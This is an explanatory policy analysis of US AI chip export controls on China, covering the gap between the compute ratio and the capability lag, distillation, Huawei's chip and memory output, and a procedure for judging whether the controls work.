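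Data is scarcest on whether the controls serve their aim. If the aim is to limit deployment, slow or rationed services are relevant evidence. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* described dropped connections and usage limits in 2025, and complaints about Moonshot's Kimi K2 that the company acknowledged. For military aims, SCSP found documented state use of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, but that does not show how useful the models were. If the aim is simply a lead, someone has to decide how long it should be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and getting no clear answer.

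### Where the 16-to-1 ratio and the six-month gap come from

80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but that Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Both numbers come from an October 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP).

According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the ratio of 16 compares the top American laboratories with Chinese ones and includes chips that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The ratio between the two countries is only about 7, based on Epoch AI's national shares of 72 and 10 percent. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, describes the 16 more narrowly, as an advantage in training compute rather than in all of a laboratory's compute.

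Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on its Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023. This capability gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites similar estimates from Mozilla and from Epoch AI's comparison of two models.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
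| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models on a combined index | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |

Index points can be converted into months. SCSP gives approximate scores of 142 for the American frontier in January 2025 and 163 for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. That is a rise of 21 points in 17 months, or about 1.2 a month. At that rate, the American frontier would have passed Kimi K3's score of 158 around February 2026, five months before Kimi K3's release.

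Percentage gaps between American and Chinese models are much less useful, because they depend on the scale used. The Next Web (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index, and The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports one of 6 percent from Bloomberg Intelligence. On another index, the best American model scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese model 47, a gap of 28 percent. Stanford's figure comes from a website where people choose between two models' answers. Heffernan gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464, which on the usual scale for such ratings means that people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 to every score would not change that rate, but it would reduce the gap from 2.7 to 1.6 percent.

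### Why the lag is shorter than the ratio implies

If a rival has 1/R of the leader's compute and its compute grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches the leader's present level after

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln g.

Training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year. With R = 16, the lag is ln 16 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 21 months, which is more than three times the measured gap.

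Much of the difference disappears once better methods are included. If both sides can use those methods, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, which shortens the lag to about 12 months. IFP's own estimate is 13 months, based on how capability has risen with compute in the past.

| Compute ratio | Growth of 3.3 times a year | 5 times | 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 28 months | 21 months | 12 months |
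| 7 to 1 | 20 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 4 to 1 | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |

The slowest rate is the growth in training compute for notable models since 2022 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Release dates explain some of the rest. ChinaTalk adds two months to the gap because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The true gap would then be about eight and a half months, which leaves four or five of IFP's 13 months unexplained.

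IFP attributes a larger amount, six and a half months, to distillation. Halving a lag is equivalent to reducing the compute ratio to its square root, here from 16 to 4. This is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Distillation would have to eliminate three quarters of a laboratory's computing needs to have the same effect by saving compute.

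IFP's estimate of how much distillation adds to a Chinese laboratory's effective compute seems too high. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques. If that share were just over half and distillation replaced all of it, the laboratory's effective compute would roughly double. IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. In one, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. A leading Chinese model has much less to learn from a slightly better American model than a small model has to learn from a large one.

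People who build models disagree about how much distillation matters. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and that the large gains come afterwards, from the model's own attempts at problems. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the benefits are very uneven and largest for laboratories that have not yet built their own training process for a skill. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to The Straits Times.

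Followers also save compute by avoiding the leader's failed experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A company that already knows which methods work can skip much of the rest. According to ChinaTalk, datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning also often become far cheaper within months. These savings would continue even if nobody could copy another company's outputs.

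Greater efficiency at Chinese laboratories explains less than one might expect. An efficient method narrows the gap only while the leader lacks it, and Chinese companies publish most of their best models. ChinaTalk also cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who argues that laboratories with little compute have no obvious advantage in finding better methods because they can run fewer experiments.

IFP's ratio already includes rented chips, so they do not explain the small gap, but they do matter for policy. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they make up a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it can use for frontier training. Without that third, the ratio would rise from 16 to 24, and the expected lag from 13 to about 15 months. The six months in the title are months of compute growth. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report, cites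 an IFP forecast that China's computing power would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027 without the November rule on remote access. At that rate, China would need about four months to replace a lost fifth and seven or eight to replace a lost third. The delay in capability would be shorter because methods also improve.

The difference between total and training compute could resolve the puzzle without distillation. Suppose an American laboratory puts 10 percent of its compute into final training runs and a Chinese one puts in 40 percent. If the American laboratory has 16 times as much total compute, it has only four times as much for those runs, which implies a lag of about six months. The 40 percent is invented, but a company with fewer users and fewer experiments may well use a larger share of its chips for training. Heim makes a related point in *Chinese AI Will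 Match America's* by comparison with manufacturing, where a company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but not in large quantities. This explanation fails, however, if IFP's figure of 16 already refers only to training compute.

Benchmark scores may also overstate the abilities of followers' models, since followers can train for well-known tests. When new tests were added in late 2026 to the index on which the leading models now score 65 and 47, Chinese models fell slightly further behind. In the British and American government tests of hacking ability, Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models, although it scored only about five points below Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch index. These results suggest that a combined index can understate the gap in some skills, but they don't show by how many months.

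The most likely explanation for the remaining months is a combination of distillation, cheaper imitation and a greater focus on training. Recent events may help to separate their effects. Anthropic says its newest defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If IFP is right and the defences last, the gap should grow towards a year during 2027.

### Huawei's chips and their memory

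Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It breaks the 2026 figure down by the memory each chip uses.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory from stockpiles and earlier smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
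| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The 240,000 chips in the third row are the 16 percent that 80,000 Hours describes as using Chinese-made memory. If the slower memory is Chinese too, about two thirds of Huawei's chips contain domestic memory. That would be better for China's self-sufficiency, but the slower memory limits what the chips can do well. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei will have to replace the memory for the 430,000 chips in the second row.

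The 1.5 million chips have as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. An Ascend 950 does about half as many operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei is more competitive on price for work that depends on moving data quickly, such as generating answers. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

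Forecasts consistently show Huawei remaining far behind Nvidia this decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at about 220 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

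The Council on Foreign Relations earlier forecast that Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and called its production assumptions very aggressive. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. But that number overstates how many China manufactured, because many of the processors came from TSMC. Heim reports that TSMC made about three million processors for Huawei through a front company before the arrangement was discovered in 2024.

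SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, is more optimistic about China's own factories. It calculates that they could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they made nothing else. But processors are of little use without memory, and only a fifth of the newest high-bandwidth memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

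Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next flagship model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. People familiar with the project told the Wall Street Journal that success would indicate that domestic chips can handle frontier training, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Success would be weaker evidence that China has enough chips. If Huawei's chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed, 200,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. That is less than a seventh of Huawei's output for 2026, so China could train one large model and still lack the chips to serve its users or supply several competing laboratories.

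### Did the controls backfire?

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* describes how the shortage of American chips encouraged a domestic industry. Some provinces offered electricity discounts of up to half to large data centres that used Chinese chips, and new guidelines then required government-supported data centres to use only Chinese chips. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic products will take nearly 90 percent of China's market for advanced AI chips in 2026. Nvidia's share was 66 percent in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware.

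Market share exaggerates China's shift to domestic chips because it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or buy from smugglers. IFP expects American designs to provide about 65 percent of Chinese AI computing power in 2027. Domestic chips can therefore dominate legal sales in China while American ones still provide most of the computing power. The domestic share can also rise simply because imports have stopped.

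The opposing view is that China would have replaced American chips anyway. Its Made in China 2025 plan set goals for producing more chips at home in 2015, seven years before the broad controls. Beijing also held back imports of Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed them. When it relaxed its position in July 2026, analysts told The Star that the purpose was to ease a training bottleneck temporarily and that self-sufficiency remained the goal (*Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200*, 2026). Beijing's decisions on the H200 are good evidence that lifting the controls now would not end China's effort, but weaker evidence of what China would have done without them, because they came after several years of American restrictions.

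Both views can be partly right. The controls probably increased demand for Chinese chips, while the restrictions on equipment and memory limited how many China could make. The controls would have backfired, in the sense of giving China more computing power, only if they increased domestic production by more than they reduced imports. If China could have bought a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would have gained 2.3 million H100 equivalents, more than two and a half times Huawei's entire output. Even if Huawei made all its chips because of the controls, China would have less computing power in 2026 than if it could have bought that share of Nvidia's output. The argument that the controls backfired is more plausible for the 2030s, when a large Chinese industry might also supply other countries.

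### A procedure for reviewing the controls

A review needs an estimate, made in advance, of what would happen without the control. For the rule on remote access, this can be IFP's forecast that China would have 8.8 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. If the rule ended all renting and China replaced none of it, the total would be 6 million. ChinaTalk's range for China's current compute is wider than that 2.8 million difference, so one new estimate will not show whether the rule worked. Repeating the estimate every quarter with the same method would help, because errors that stay constant do not affect the trend.

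| Indicator | Position in late 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that leading Chinese laboratories can use for training | About a third of frontier-usable compute is rented abroad | Input denied |
| Rental prices and idle chips in Southeast Asia | Reports of excess capacity after the rule | Input denied |
| Usable share of CXMT's newest memory | About a fifth | Substitution |
| Lag at the release of each Chinese flagship | About six or seven months | Capability |
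| Time between a laboratory's major releases | About six months for Moonshot | Capability |
| Service limits, military use, or whatever the stated aim concerns | Scattered reports | Aim |

The lag should be measured at the same point in each release cycle, because it grows until the next Chinese model appears. If a company goes from releasing a model every six months to every 12, its average lag rises by three months, even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release as before. In a Reuters report carried by VOA, a person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the company's release cycle by at least six months.

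How long to wait before judging a restriction depends on the reserves companies can draw on and how early in AI development the restriction applies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have no other profitable business to support them, so the effects should appear first at these smaller companies. Existing providers of rented chips have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and a large model that begins training after that date is unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027. If release cycles stretch to a year, the rule on remote access cannot fairly be judged before early 2028. Limits on distillation affect the later stages of training and should show results by mid-2027, while controls on chipmaking equipment need several years.

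Two policies changed within a few months of each other, so a wider gap in 2027 will not by itself show which one worked. Comparing companies can help. VOA quotes the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than some other developers do, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. If Moonshot falls behind much faster than DeepSeek, the rule on renting is the more likely cause. If they fall behind at a similar rate, better defences against distillation are more likely to be the reason, although trouble with Huawei's chips could also delay DeepSeek.

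| Result | Likely explanation | Where to move effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratories' compute grows as fast as forecast without the rule | Evasion or generous licensing | Enforcing the existing rule before adding another |
| Compute grows more slowly, but the lag is unchanged in early 2028 | Imitation or better methods | Limits on model outputs, then protection of algorithmic secrets |
| Chinese memory production rises much faster than forecast | Domestic substitution | Equipment for making memory, and its servicing |
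| The lag grows, but Chinese AI spreads faster at home and abroad | Frontier models matter less for adoption | Adoption and exports |
| The lag grows, but small groups still get dangerous capabilities | Open-weight models or weak safeguards | Security of weights and monitoring of customers |

A government should decide before the results arrive how large a change would count as evidence that a restriction is working. The lag has averaged seven months but ranged from four to 14, so an increase from six and a half to nine months after one Chinese release could easily be chance. If the next two Chinese flagship models, from different companies, are also at least nine months behind, and their developers have less compute than the earlier forecast implied, the control is probably working.
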